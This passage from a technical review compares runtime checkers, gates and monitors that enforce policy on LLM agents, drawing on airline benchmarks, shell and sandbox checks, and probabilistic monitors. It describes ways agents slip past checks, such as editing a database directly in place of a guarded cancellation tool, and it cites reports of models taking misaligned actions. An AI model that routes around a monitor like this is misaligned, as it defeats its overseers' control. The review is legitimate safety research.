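| 4–5 | The agent cancels and sends no confirmation | N3 | Yes |
| 6 | The agent wrongly refuses to cancel | No | No |
| 7 | The checker blocks a cancellation, and the agent changes the flight instead | No | Yes |
| 8–10 | The checker blocks a cancellation, and the agent gives up | No | No |

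"Right outcome" here means the bookings end up as they should, which is mostly what the airline benchmarks score. We assume that without the checker the agent would behave the same, except that it would cancel the bookings of customers 7 to 10.

| Measure | With the checker | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden cancellations blocked | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Conformance (no norm broken) | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
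| Task success (right outcome) | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Safe success (both) | 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The checker blocks everything it should and doubles conformance, but only one more customer gets proper service. In three of the four blocked attempts, the customer stays on the old flight.

The fifth measure is consistency, the share of tasks that end in a safe success in every run. Suppose a second run also has four safe successes, but for customers 1, 2, 4 and 8. Only customers 1 and 2 had safe successes in both runs, so consistency is 20%.

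Measured compliance also depends on whether a study counts calls or tasks. An agent that makes 19 compliant calls and one non-compliant call in a single task scores 95% by calls and 0% by tasks.

### What a perfect score shows

If the auditor had used only the checker's own rules, N1 and N2, conformance with the checker would have been ten out of ten, even though customers 4 and 5 would still have had no confirmation. An audit that shares the checker's rules also misses violations when a rule is present but wrong. A checker with the one-way version of N2 lets the agent cancel booking A, and an audit with that formula finds no violation.

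Most of the 100% figures in the field come from circular scoring, in which the same rules both block an agent's actions and score them. The perfect conformance of Soteria and Agent-C is an example. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their checks prevent violations by construction, so they measured violations only in runs without blocking. Although a perfect circular score doesn't show that the formulas capture the policy, it is still a useful software test because it shows that the checker intercepted every relevant call and that the agent found no way around it.

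Circular scoring also affects comparisons between systems. He and colleagues compared Soteria with other monitors by counting violations of Soteria's own specifications, so a monitor built on a different but reasonable interpretation of the policy would lose points for the difference.

An independent test needs several things:

- Someone who has not seen the enforced formulas writes the scoring rules from the policy text.
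- The team fixes both sets of rules before the final run, and runs it on tasks that nobody used to tune them.
- The scoring covers required actions that the agent omitted, as well as forbidden ones it took.
- A person reads some cases on which the two sets of rules agree, because both authors may have misread the same clause.

Yu and colleagues meet part of this standard. They scored NOMOS, their compiled gate, with separate handwritten rules, although those rules shared at least one mistake with the gate. The share of database-changing calls that broke a scoring rule fell from 66.3% to 2.6% on airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% on retail tasks. The counts behind the percentages are more revealing:

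| Agent and tasks | Rule-breaking calls, without → with the gate | Other calls, without → with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-26B, airline | 234 → 3 | 119 → 113 |
| gemma-4-26B, retail | 188 → 40 | 423 → 542 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, airline | 359 → 2 | 54 → 26 |

With gemma, the gate removed the noncompliant calls and left the number of compliant calls almost unchanged on airline tasks. On retail tasks, the gemma agent made more compliant calls than before. Llama's compliant calls fell by half, so its low violation rate is partly due to the agent doing much less.

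The violation rate without the gate also depends on how one reads the policy's confirmation clause. For gemma in the airline domain, the rate is 66.3% under the stricter reading and 36.8% if one "yes" can cover a batch of changes.

### MANTRA: tests built from the manual

Writing a second set of rules by hand is slow. *MANTRA* automates much of the work in five steps:

1. Software splits a procedural manual into chunks and selects a few, often related ones.
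2. GPT-5.4 writes a task that falls under those chunks, with specific names and amounts.
3. It writes checks on the trace, such as calls the agent must make, calls it must not make, and the order of two calls.
4. Separately, it writes a "world model" that specifies when each tool is available and what the tool changes.
5. Z3 compares the two on sequences of up to 16 calls, and a language model repairs whichever one seems wrong, for up to five rounds.

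Z3 searches for mismatches between the checks and the world model. Suppose the checks for an airline task require only a cancellation, but the world model makes the cancellation tool available only after a lookup. Z3 can return a sequence that cancels without a lookup, which suggests that the checks are too loose. It also looks for a sequence that the world model permits but that fails exactly one check, which may mean that check is too strict.

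The pipeline generated 703 tests in six domains, including the airline, retail and telecoms policies from τ²-bench and a cabin-safety manual of more than 16,000 words. The automatic comparison validated 297 of them, and the researchers kept 285 of those after inspecting them by hand.

Six small or inexpensive models attempted every test five times without any checker. GPT-5.4-mini passed 35.4% of its attempts on the retail tests. It passed 54.4% of those tests at least once, but only 24.6% all five times.

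The models failed 10,895 individual checks, for these reasons:

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| The agent never made a required call | 58% |
| An ordering rule failed because a call it refers to never happened | 18% |
| The agent made a forbidden call | 20% |
| The agent made the right calls in the wrong order | 2% |
| None of several acceptable alternatives happened | 1% |

Most of the missing calls were lookups. In one retail test, a customer wants to swap an item on an order that the agent may no longer change. In each of five attempts, Qwen3.6, the strongest model overall, made six lookups and correctly changed nothing. Two smaller models looked up the order and immediately tried to change it in all five of their attempts.

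A monitor can prevent that kind of failure by blocking the change until the agent has done the lookups, but it can't help if the agent never makes a call that it could block. A study that counts only forbidden calls would miss most of the failures in the table, although some of the required lookups may matter little to the customer.

The tests also contain errors. One required the agent to give a diabetic patient cookies, because the selected chunk mentioned them as an example and a different chunk listed the other suitable foods. Other checks required one exact spelling of an address. The researchers corrected or removed the faulty checks they found. The solver could not have found them because they contained no contradictions. The same model wrote both formal accounts, so it could have misread a passage the same way twice. The researchers looked for such cases and found none.

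Nobody has published results on these tests with and without a solver-based checker. The tests would suit this comparison because their rules come from a different process than the checker's.

### Four deterministic gates

The clearest evidence that checks can raise task success comes from Reddy and colleagues, whose July 2026 study used ordinary code and no solver. Their four checks, which they call gates, run just before a tool changes the database:

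- The cancellation gate blocks cancellations that the fare, timing, insurance or flown-flight rules forbid.
- The baggage gate blocks wrong prices for bags and the removal of bags.
- The passenger gate blocks changes to the number of passengers.
- The read-first gate blocks changes to any record the agent has not read.

When a gate blocks a call, it returns a reason, and the agent can try something else. The benchmark scores task success against its own answer key, so the scoring is independent of the gates.

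With gpt-4o-mini, success on the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, over five runs per task. Fifteen more runs per task with new random seeds gave almost the same increase, from 30.8% to 43.1%. Consistency improved more, with the probability of succeeding in all five runs rising from 8.0% to 26.0%.

With gpt-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. Reddy and colleagues call this result suggestive because they did not replicate it and the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points.

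If the gates caused the gains, the gains should appear on tasks where a gate blocked something:

| Tasks | gpt-4o-mini | gpt-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| A gate blocked at least one call | 13.8% → 33.1% (26 tasks) | 33.3% → 66.7% (18 tasks) |
| No gate blocked anything | 46.7% → 51.7% (24 tasks) | 76.9% → 74.4% (32 tasks) |

They did, and the small movements on the other tasks are consistent with chance.

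Nearly all the benefit came from the cancellation gate. The researchers tested five gates, including one for basic economy fares, by removing them one at a time. Removing the cancellation gate lowered success by two points, while removing any of the others raised it by three to six. The baggage gate blocked 42 calls, 40 of which were correct according to the answer key.

The cancellation gate is especially effective against false claims. In one task, the customer gives the agent false information to get a forbidden cancellation. Agents with the gate solved this task 16 times out of 16, while agents without it solved it at most once in 16, because the gate checks the booking record, not the customer's claims. In another task, the gates repeatedly blocked gpt-4o-mini, which never found a permitted plan and failed all five runs.

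Two negative controls tested gates where they were not expected to help. On eight retail tasks, where the tools already reject most forbidden calls, success fell from 62.5% without gates to 57.8% with them. The difference could be due to chance, and it came largely from a bug in one gate. The other control was BFCL, a general test of tool use in which bad calls usually produce an error. The gate blocked nothing in 200 tasks, and success was 52.5% without it and 51.0% with it.

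The researchers wrote the gates from the policy, but they chose which gates to include using the same 50 tasks they used for evaluation, and the replication reran those tasks with different random seeds. They also did not test whether a prompt stressing the same four rules would have worked as well, or how much of the gain came from the reasons the gates returned.

### The main studies side by side

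An asterisk in the table marks circular scoring. "Compliance" is the share of tasks with no violation unless the cell specifies otherwise. All figures show the result without the checker first, then with it.

| Study | Model | Test | Rules checked | Compliance | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | gpt-4o-mini | Airline | 4 gates | not reported | 29.6% → 42.0% |
| Reddy and colleagues | gpt-5.2 | Airline | 4 gates | not reported | 61.2% → 71.6% |
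| Hong and colleagues | GPT-4o | Airline | 42 requirements | 48% → 100%* | 36% → 48% |
| Hong and colleagues | GPT-5 | Airline | 42 requirements | at least 70% → 100%* | 68% → 70% |
| Hong and colleagues | GPT-5 | In-car assistant | 17 requirements | 79% → 100%* | 59% → 72% |
| Winston and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | Airline | Policy as SMT constraints | about 50% → 71% of writes valid | little change |
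| Yu and colleagues | gemma-4-26B | Airline | 10 compiled rules | 34% → 97% of writes | significantly higher for 2 to 4 successes in a row |
| Kamath and colleagues (Agent-C) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Airline, original τ-bench | Temporal rules | 70% → 100%* | 42.0% → 43.5% (safe success) |
| He and colleagues (Soteria) | Claude Opus 4.6 | Airline | 24 formulas | 82% → 100%* | 64% → 88% |
| He and colleagues (Soteria) | Claude Opus 4.6 | Toolathlon | 41 formulas | 56% → 100%* | 30% → 19% |
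| Sah and colleagues (Verifier Tax) | GLM-4-9B | Airline, original τ-bench | Policy, judged by a language model | not reported | 28.7% → 25.3% |

The rows differ in their agents, test editions, simulated customers and definitions of a violation, so they are not a ranking, and only the change within each row is very informative.

### Why some studies find a cost and others a gain

The most important difference between the benchmarks is whether breaking a rule also makes the task fail. On the airline tests, a forbidden cancellation usually leaves the database in the wrong state, which fails the task. Blocking the call gives the agent another chance to succeed. On Toolathlon, one of Soteria's rules requires an agent to read a file back after writing it. An agent that skips this step may still produce the right file and get full credit, so enforcing the rule adds work and can't raise the score.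 Safe success on Toolathlon still rose.

The airline tests also reward inaction. Kang and colleagues count 24 of the 50 tasks as requiring a refusal, so an agent that refused everything might pass nearly half of them. This probably explains how Llama-3.3-70B succeeded significantly more often with the gate from Yu and colleagues, even though it made 28 database changes instead of 413. A company whose customers mostly make legitimate requests should expect a smaller gain.

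False alarms can stop an agent from completing legitimate tasks. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, NOMOS cut the share of successful attacks on gemma from 46.5% to zero. Success on the user's own task rose slightly under attack, from 64.9% to 67.4%, but fell from 79.2% to 70.8% without an attack. With so few banking tasks, that fall could be chance, but the gate does block some payments that users want. It allows payments only to accounts that the user has named or paid before, so it blocks a requested bill payment when the account number appears only in the bill.

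Task selection can also inflate a gain. The four gates added 12 points across all 50 airline tasks, but 30 points on eight tasks that Reddy and colleagues chose because they had many violations. FORGE, a system that translates policies into a logic-programming language, raised success from 58% to 98%, but this was measured on six selected tasks.

Finally, an agent whose action is blocked has to find a better one. The Verifier Tax study found that weak models often can't. Soteria's verified plan seems to help because it shows the agent which steps remain.

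### How certain the evidence is

In a 2026 systematic review, Dantas and colleagues rated the evidence for nine principal claims from 38 studies. They used GRADE, a system from medicine with four levels of certainty (High, Moderate, Low and Very Low). They rated two claims Moderate and seven Very Low.

Neither of the two Moderate claims is about enforcement. One is that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a safety benchmark of 2,000 cases. The other is that language models produce well-formed temporal logic more than 90% of the time, though well-formed logic can still have the wrong meaning. The Very Low claims include the Verifier Tax and the claim that runtime enforcement achieves 100% conformance.

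A rating of Very Low means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the published one, not that the claim is false. Every claim started at High and dropped one level for each kind of weakness. The seven lowest claims each dropped three levels, for problems such as missing confidence intervals, a narrow or simulated test, and support from only one or two studies. Under GRADE's usual rules, observational evidence starts at Low, so these ratings are, if anything, too high.

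The rating for 100% conformance reflects uncertainty about whether agents would comply with the policy itself in other domains. Another team that enforced and scored with the same rules would almost certainly get 100% again, because a working monitor guarantees it.

The review phrases the Verifier Tax claim as "Enforcement reduces SSR" (safe success rate), but safe success in that study was no higher without a verifier than with one.

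The review is also limited because one person selected the studies. When three of its authors repeated the search in September 2026, they agreed well on what to include but found ten eligible earlier papers that the original search had missed. The 38 studies also don't include those by Reddy, Hong, Yu or He and their colleagues. These other studies add evidence from more models, and Reddy and colleagues replicated their main result on new seeds. But most of these studies use the same 50 airline tasks, so they do little to fix the narrowness that lowered the ratings.

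### Whether stronger models shrink the benefit

Stronger models break fewer rules unaided. In the airline runs by Hong and colleagues, GPT-5 broke rules less often than GPT-4o and gained less from blocking. Agent-C helped small open models much more than it helped Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The results from Reddy and colleagues show a force that works against this. The gain from a gate is roughly

gain ≈ (share of tasks where a gate blocks something) × (gain on those tasks)

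For gpt-4o-mini, this is 0.52 × 19 points, or about 10 points. For gpt-5.2, it is 0.36 × 33 points, or about 12. The gates blocked the stronger model on fewer tasks, but it improved more on those tasks. Similarly, in Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6 broke the fewest rules on the airline tasks without checks, yet adding checks raised its safe success by 36 points, compared with 26 for GPT-5.4-mini.

So the benefit for task success should shrink once violations become rare, but it need not shrink steadily before then. All of these models are now behind the frontier, so the studies can't show how much of the gain remains for the best current models.

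The benefit for compliance lasts longer, because an airline cares about the remaining violations as well as the average. If an agent broke a norm in one conversation in a thousand, an airline with 50,000 conversations a day would still have 50 violations a day. Customers who want something forbidden also raise the rate. GPT-5 broke rules far more often on hostile medical-records tasks than on ordinary ones, and a check that reads the database works equally well on both.

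## Extending the method to open-ended agents

Most of the agents described so far choose from a short list of tools. Many agents in everyday use instead have a shell, which runs any command the computer accepts, or a web browser, where they can click on anything.

Suppose the airline gives its agent a shell on the booking server. The agent can then remove a booking by calling the cancellation tool, editing the database, or running a maintenance script. The formula for N1 forbids cancel(b) on a flown booking, but cancel(b) is true only when the agent calls the cancellation tool. If the agent deletes a flown booking's record directly from the database, the formula remains true even though the booking has been removed.

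A skeptic could build a general argument on cases like this:

1. The agent can take actions that no one listed.
2. A shell command or web click has effects that no contract describes.
3. Plans change as results arrive, so a proof about the first plan soon lapses.
4. Norms for open settings are too vague to formalize.
5. The number of states grows with the length of the plan, until no checker can cover them.

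The conclusion would be that proofs about plans are useful only for agents with a fixed set of tools.

All five premises are partly true, but the argument assumes that a checker must model everything the agent could do. A designer can instead restrict the agent's actions, check results rather than commands, or prove properties of only one stage of the work. Each option keeps only part of the original guarantee. Vague norms are the hardest problem because none of these options makes a norm more precise.

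### Actions that no one listed

The first premise is clearly true of agents with a shell or a browser, because nobody can list every command or web page in advance. Giving an agent a limited assignment doesn't solve this. Anthropic reported in an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its Claude models that the models took misaligned actions while working on their assigned exercises.

The simplest solution is to replace the shell with tools that each do one job and accept only arguments of a specified type. An agent that has `cancel_booking(booking_id)` and no shell can't edit the database directly. The tools then give a complete list of the agent's possible actions, so a proof can cover all of them. Hong and colleagues recommend this approach for companies that can't tolerate a single serious incident.

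Narrow tools limit the agent to jobs that someone foresaw. An airline can accept that limit, but a programmer's assistant has to run code that other people wrote. Some tools are also broader than they look. For example, `run_tests()` takes no arguments, yet it runs whatever the test files contain.

A designer who keeps the shell can have the software refuse any action that lacks a contract. Every action that runs then has a known precondition and effect, so the guarantee for safety properties still holds if the contracts are correct. A single careless entry can undo this, because permitting the command `python` permits any program written in Python. Refusing actions by default also removes any assurance that the agent will finish. If the airline forgot to write a contract for the mail tool, the agent could cancel a booking and then be unable to email the confirmation.

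Many systems have a middle option between allowing an action and refusing it. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) sorts commands into safe, unsafe and uncertain. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes three levels of permission: the agent may read freely, it may make changes inside an isolated workspace, and it needs a person's approval for actions such as using the network, publishing software or deleting files.

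Human approval replaces the proof with a judgment, which can be hasty. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from Anthropic that users approve 93% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, its coding agent. Most of those requests may have been harmless, but people who approve almost everything are likely to miss a harmful one.

### Checking a command before it runs

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) measured how much is lost by refusing two common kinds of action, shell commands and edits to code files. The checks are ordinary code that runs in a few milliseconds without a solver.

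The edit test used 640 edits to 224 Python files to simulate a file changing after the agent reads it but before the edit arrives. When an edit identified its target by line number, a shift of one line corrupted the file without an error message in 99.1% of cases. Edits that quoted the code they were replacing never changed the wrong place if the software required an exact match. They failed with an error, and the agent could try again.

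Exact matching rejects many edits that a person would consider unambiguous, so Althoubi also built a more flexible version. It accepts an inexact match only if the match is close and clearly better than the next-best one. Because it refused uncertain matches, this version made only one silent mistake in 8,320 trials, but it applied only 51% of single edits to files that had changed. Looser matching applied 98% of those edits correctly and put the other 2% in the wrong place.

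The same lesson applies to narrow tools. If the airline's cancellation tool accepted "the second booking in the list", reordering the list would make it cancel the wrong booking. A tool that requires the booking number and the passenger's name can reject the request when they don't match.

For shell commands, the checker tests whether the syntax is valid, whether the program exists, and whether the program accepts the options given. Althoubi tried it on 9,930 commands for 482 programs, with four-fifths of the commands made deliberately invalid. It caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly rejected 10.0% of the valid ones. The first two tests alone caught half of the invalid commands and rejected no valid ones. All the wrong rejections involved options that the software had failed to find in the programs' help pages.

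Accepting one ambiguous type of option reduced false alarms to 7.0% without lowering the detection rate. However, none of the invalid commands in the test had an error of that type, so the test could not have shown a drop in detection.

These results provide little evidence about whether the checker prevents harm. A command that names a nonexistent program only produces an error message, so catching it early mainly saves a step. As Althoubi notes, the checker tests whether a command can run as written, and a valid command can still be harmful. For example, a well-formed command that deletes the booking database would pass all three tests.

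### Checking effects instead of commands

The second premise is also true as stated. Wu, Chen and colleagues give the example of `make clean && make`, which programmers use to delete old build files and rebuild a program. The command's effect depends on a file in the project. In one project it deletes only the build files, and in another it deletes the source code and its history, so no contract for the command could cover both. Harm can be just as hard to foresee when choosing between tools. In an example from *SABER* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, one tool moves files safely while another plausible choice deletes a shared cache.

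Caper, the system in *Shall We Approve?*, runs the command first and decides afterwards:

1. It takes a snapshot of the isolated environment in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there, with the network switched off, and records what the command does.
3. It condenses the record into a short report of file changes, attempted connections, output, and any reads of passwords or keys.
4. A language model compares the report with the user's request. If it approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

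On 682 tasks from SABER, 6.7% ended in harm with Caper, compared with 14.8% for the best of six existing systems. The researchers also built 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command runs a tool that deletes or overwrites a protected file. Of these, 7.8% ended in harm with Caper and at least 35.3% with each of the other six. Caper blocked the command in only 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. The second test favors Caper because the researchers hid the harm where a check of the command's text can't find it, but such hidden effects are the problem the skeptic raises.

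Since a language model makes the final decision, Caper proves nothing. A formalized norm could take over part of the job if it refers to effects. For the airline, N1 would compare the bookings before and after a command:

```
def breaks_n1(before, after):
    return any(b.flown and b.active and not after.is_active(b.id)
               for b in before.bookings)
```

This needs no list of commands to catch the loss of a flown booking, whether the agent called the cancellation tool, edited the database or ran a script. Caper also keeps the state it has just inspected, so the run it checked is the one that takes effect.

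The guarantee covers only effects that the software can see and undo. Caper can't roll back an email, so it switches off the network. *Cordon* (2026) holds back external effects and releases them together with the local changes once the whole group is approved. This works for a confirmation email, but not when the agent needs a reply before the group is approved. A command can also leave behind a script that runs after the check has passed. N3 concerns what happens later, so comparing the state at two moments can enforce it only if the second is the end of the task.

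*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* describes a sandbox that restores the earlier state when a command fails. A command that deletes the wrong bookings usually succeeds, so a system that rolls back only after an error would not undo the deletion.

### Plans that change as results arrive

If developers fix the workflow in advance and leave the language model to make decisions within it, a checker can cover every path before deployment. The structural checks in *Agentproof*, such as whether every step can reach an exit, took only about 105 milliseconds on a graph of 5,000 nodes.

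That figure comes from artificial graphs. The 18 workflows in the study had 5 to 12 nodes, and the researchers wrote typical defects into them, so the high defect rates reported earlier don't show how common defects are in workflows in use. A graph also represents only the order of the steps. If a node is labeled "run a shell command", the checker can't check what the command does.

*Agentproof* checks rules about order by pairing each node with the state of a small automaton that tracks the rule. The paper defines "after *a*, eventually *b*" as failing only if *a* happens again before *b*, so this rule form would miss violations of N3. For example, a workflow that cancels one booking and ends without a confirmation would pass.

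The proof also no longer holds if the agent adds or reroutes a step while running. Each check takes a tenth of a second, so software could easily recheck the graph after each change, although *Agentproof* leaves this to future work.

An agent without a fixed workflow can plan in stages. It plans as far as the next unknown result, has the plan verified, carries it out, and plans again. Each proof covers a short plan and uses facts that earlier stages established. Staging also helps with long jobs. Dantas and colleagues found that existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, so a job of 300 actions would need at least ten stages.

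A series of proofs about stages doesn't automatically amount to a proof about the whole job. Suppose the first stage cancels a booking and leaves the confirmation to the second, which then finds no email address on file. The airline can prevent this with a condition that must hold between stages:

I: every cancelled booking has had its confirmation.

The invariant I holds at the start, when the agent has cancelled nothing. If the verifier proves that each stage preserves I, then I holds after every stage, however many there are. Because I must hold at the end of each stage, the agent must cancel and confirm within the same stage. N1 and N2 are easier to extend, because a plan satisfies them if no stage contains a forbidden cancellation.

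The agent can still get stuck, because a stage may end in a state from which no permitted plan completes the task, and no proof about that stage would reveal this. Recovery is also poorly developed. Among the systems that Dantas and colleagues surveyed, one could replace a single forbidden call with a compliant one, but none could replace a whole section of a plan.

Reusable verified sub-plans, like those in Soteria's library, reduce the work of checking each new plan, but they may be less useful for open-ended work. On Toolathlon, where tasks are more varied, two of four models completed fewer tasks with Soteria than without checks.

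A sub-plan's proof doesn't cover the agent's decision to use that sub-plan. If a customer has two eligible bookings and the agent runs the verified sub-plan on the wrong one, every condition in the contract still holds. New kinds of tasks have no sub-plan, so the agent must either stop or continue without a proof.

### Vague norms

The benchmarks that Hong and colleagues reviewed support the fourth premise. Of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents, 38 include no explicit requirements, 14 include only broad goals, and none includes verifiable rules that apply across tasks.

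One general-purpose benchmark has verifiable rules, but each applies to a single task. For example, a web agent must ask permission before clicking the "Create group" button on GitLab, a site for sharing code. This rule is easy to check but doesn't apply to a shopping site, so someone would have to write new rules for every task. Hong and colleagues argue that a language model would write them unreliably and that few users would write them themselves.

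Benchmarks show what researchers have written down, which may be less than what is possible. Some norms for open settings are precise because they set a boundary that doesn't depend on the task:

- Never change a file outside the project folder.
- Never open a network connection after reading a password file.
- Never spend more than $50 without approval.

A program can test all three against a report of effects like Caper's, if the report includes payments. The three would prevent some of the worst outcomes, but they leave out much of what users care about. Deleting a folder inside the project might be what the user wanted or a disaster, depending on the request. No one has turned "delete only what the user wants deleted" into a formula that works for every request.

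The earlier finding that code could enforce 74% of requirements came from three agents with narrow jobs, so it can't be used to estimate the share for an agent with shell access. A realistic aim for such an agent is to prove that it respects a few boundaries and to rely on weaker checks for what it does within them.

### How fast the states multiply

The fifth premise blames the length of the plan, but the number of facts matters more. A yes/no fact has two possible values, so *n* facts have 2ⁿ combinations. A plan with *L* steps then has at most

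L × 2ⁿ

states. For a plan of 30 steps and a checker that examines a million states per second, the worst case is:

| Yes/no facts | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 960 | 0.001 seconds |
| 10 | 30,720 | 0.03 seconds |
| 20 | about 31 million | 31 seconds |
| 50 | about 34 million billion | about 1,070 years |

Doubling the plan to 60 steps doubles these figures, but so does adding a single fact. Long plans cause trouble because they tend to involve more facts. If every step introduces a new fact, a 10-step plan has about 10,000 states and a 30-step plan has about 32 billion, which would take nine hours to check.

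Real models usually have fewer reachable states than this. For example, once the agent has looked up whether a booking is flown, the answer stays fixed for the rest of that run. Model checkers such as nuXmv can also represent large sets of states with a single formula instead of visiting them one by one. Larger models can therefore be checked, but a model can still grow too large.

The best way to limit the number of combinations a checker must examine is to track only the facts that the norms mention, and to split the problem where the norms allow it. Suppose a travel agency has ten bookings, and the checker tracks whether each one is flown, eligible for cancellation, and confirmed as cancelled. These 30 facts have about a billion combinations. But N1, N2 and N3 each concern one booking at a time, so the checker can examine the bookings separately, which leaves only 10 × 2³ = 80 combinations.

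The split fails if a norm connects the bookings, as in "cancel at most two bookings per customer". A counter would solve that case. Dropping a fact that affects the plan causes the same kind of false alarm as the simplified loops discussed earlier.

Agents that start other agents multiply the number of states again. Three agents with 1,000 states each have up to a billion joint states. Dantas and colleagues report that the two studies in their survey that verify groups of agents both avoid this growth by treating the group as a single state machine, which leaves out much of what can go wrong when agents act at the same time.

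### Estimating risk instead of proving safety

When a proof is out of reach, a monitor can estimate how likely the agent is to break a norm later. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, build such a monitor from recorded runs. An expert chooses a few yes/no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the household robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of facts is a state. Software counts how often the recorded runs move from one state to another and converts the counts into probabilities:

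P(next state) = (times it followed + 1) / (visits to the current state + k)

Here k is the number of possible next states, and the added 1 prevents a possible move from getting a probability of zero just because it didn't occur in the records. During a new run, a model checker uses these probabilities to compute the chance that the agent will stay safe. If that chance falls below a threshold, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

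For the airline, suppose 20 recorded runs reached the point of cancelling a booking for a customer with no email address on file. Five went on to send a confirmation some other way, and 15 finished without sending one. With two possible outcomes, the estimated chance of complying with N3 is (5 + 1) / (20 + 2), or about 27%. The monitor can raise an alarm before the cancellation, when the agent has not yet broken any norm.

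Wang, Wei and colleagues tested the method on household tasks with GPT-4o-mini:

| Response | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop if the chance of staying safe is below 30% | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop if below 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop if below 70% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop if below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn if below 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent made it safer mainly by preventing it from doing much. Warnings were a better compromise, since they prevented about two-thirds of the unsafe runs and preserved four-fifths of the completed tasks. But about one run in seven was still unsafe, which would be unacceptable for a norm like N1.

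They also tested the monitor on self-driving software that doesn't use a language model. At a threshold of 30%, the monitor raised no false alarms and warned of violations between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds in advance. The longest warning in the paper, 38.66 seconds, came at a threshold of 70%, where the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe run.

The method has a formal guarantee that limits how far the estimated probability can be from the true one. The household models need between 530 and about 100,000 recorded runs to keep the error within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. The experiments used 30 per task, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them. Even with enough runs, the guarantee assumes that the chosen facts capture everything about the past that affects the agent's next move. A new language model could behave differently and make the old records misleading.

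The monitor suits open-ended agents because it only needs a way to observe the chosen facts, not a contract for each action. But the model leaves out any state that no recorded run has reached, so the monitor can't make a sound estimate in a new situation. Adding facts to distinguish more situations increases the number of states again. The time per decision rose from 13 milliseconds with 8 states to 28 with 16, and each extra state needs its own data. Dantas and colleagues suggest using such monitors for early warnings while blocking the clearest and most serious violations outright.
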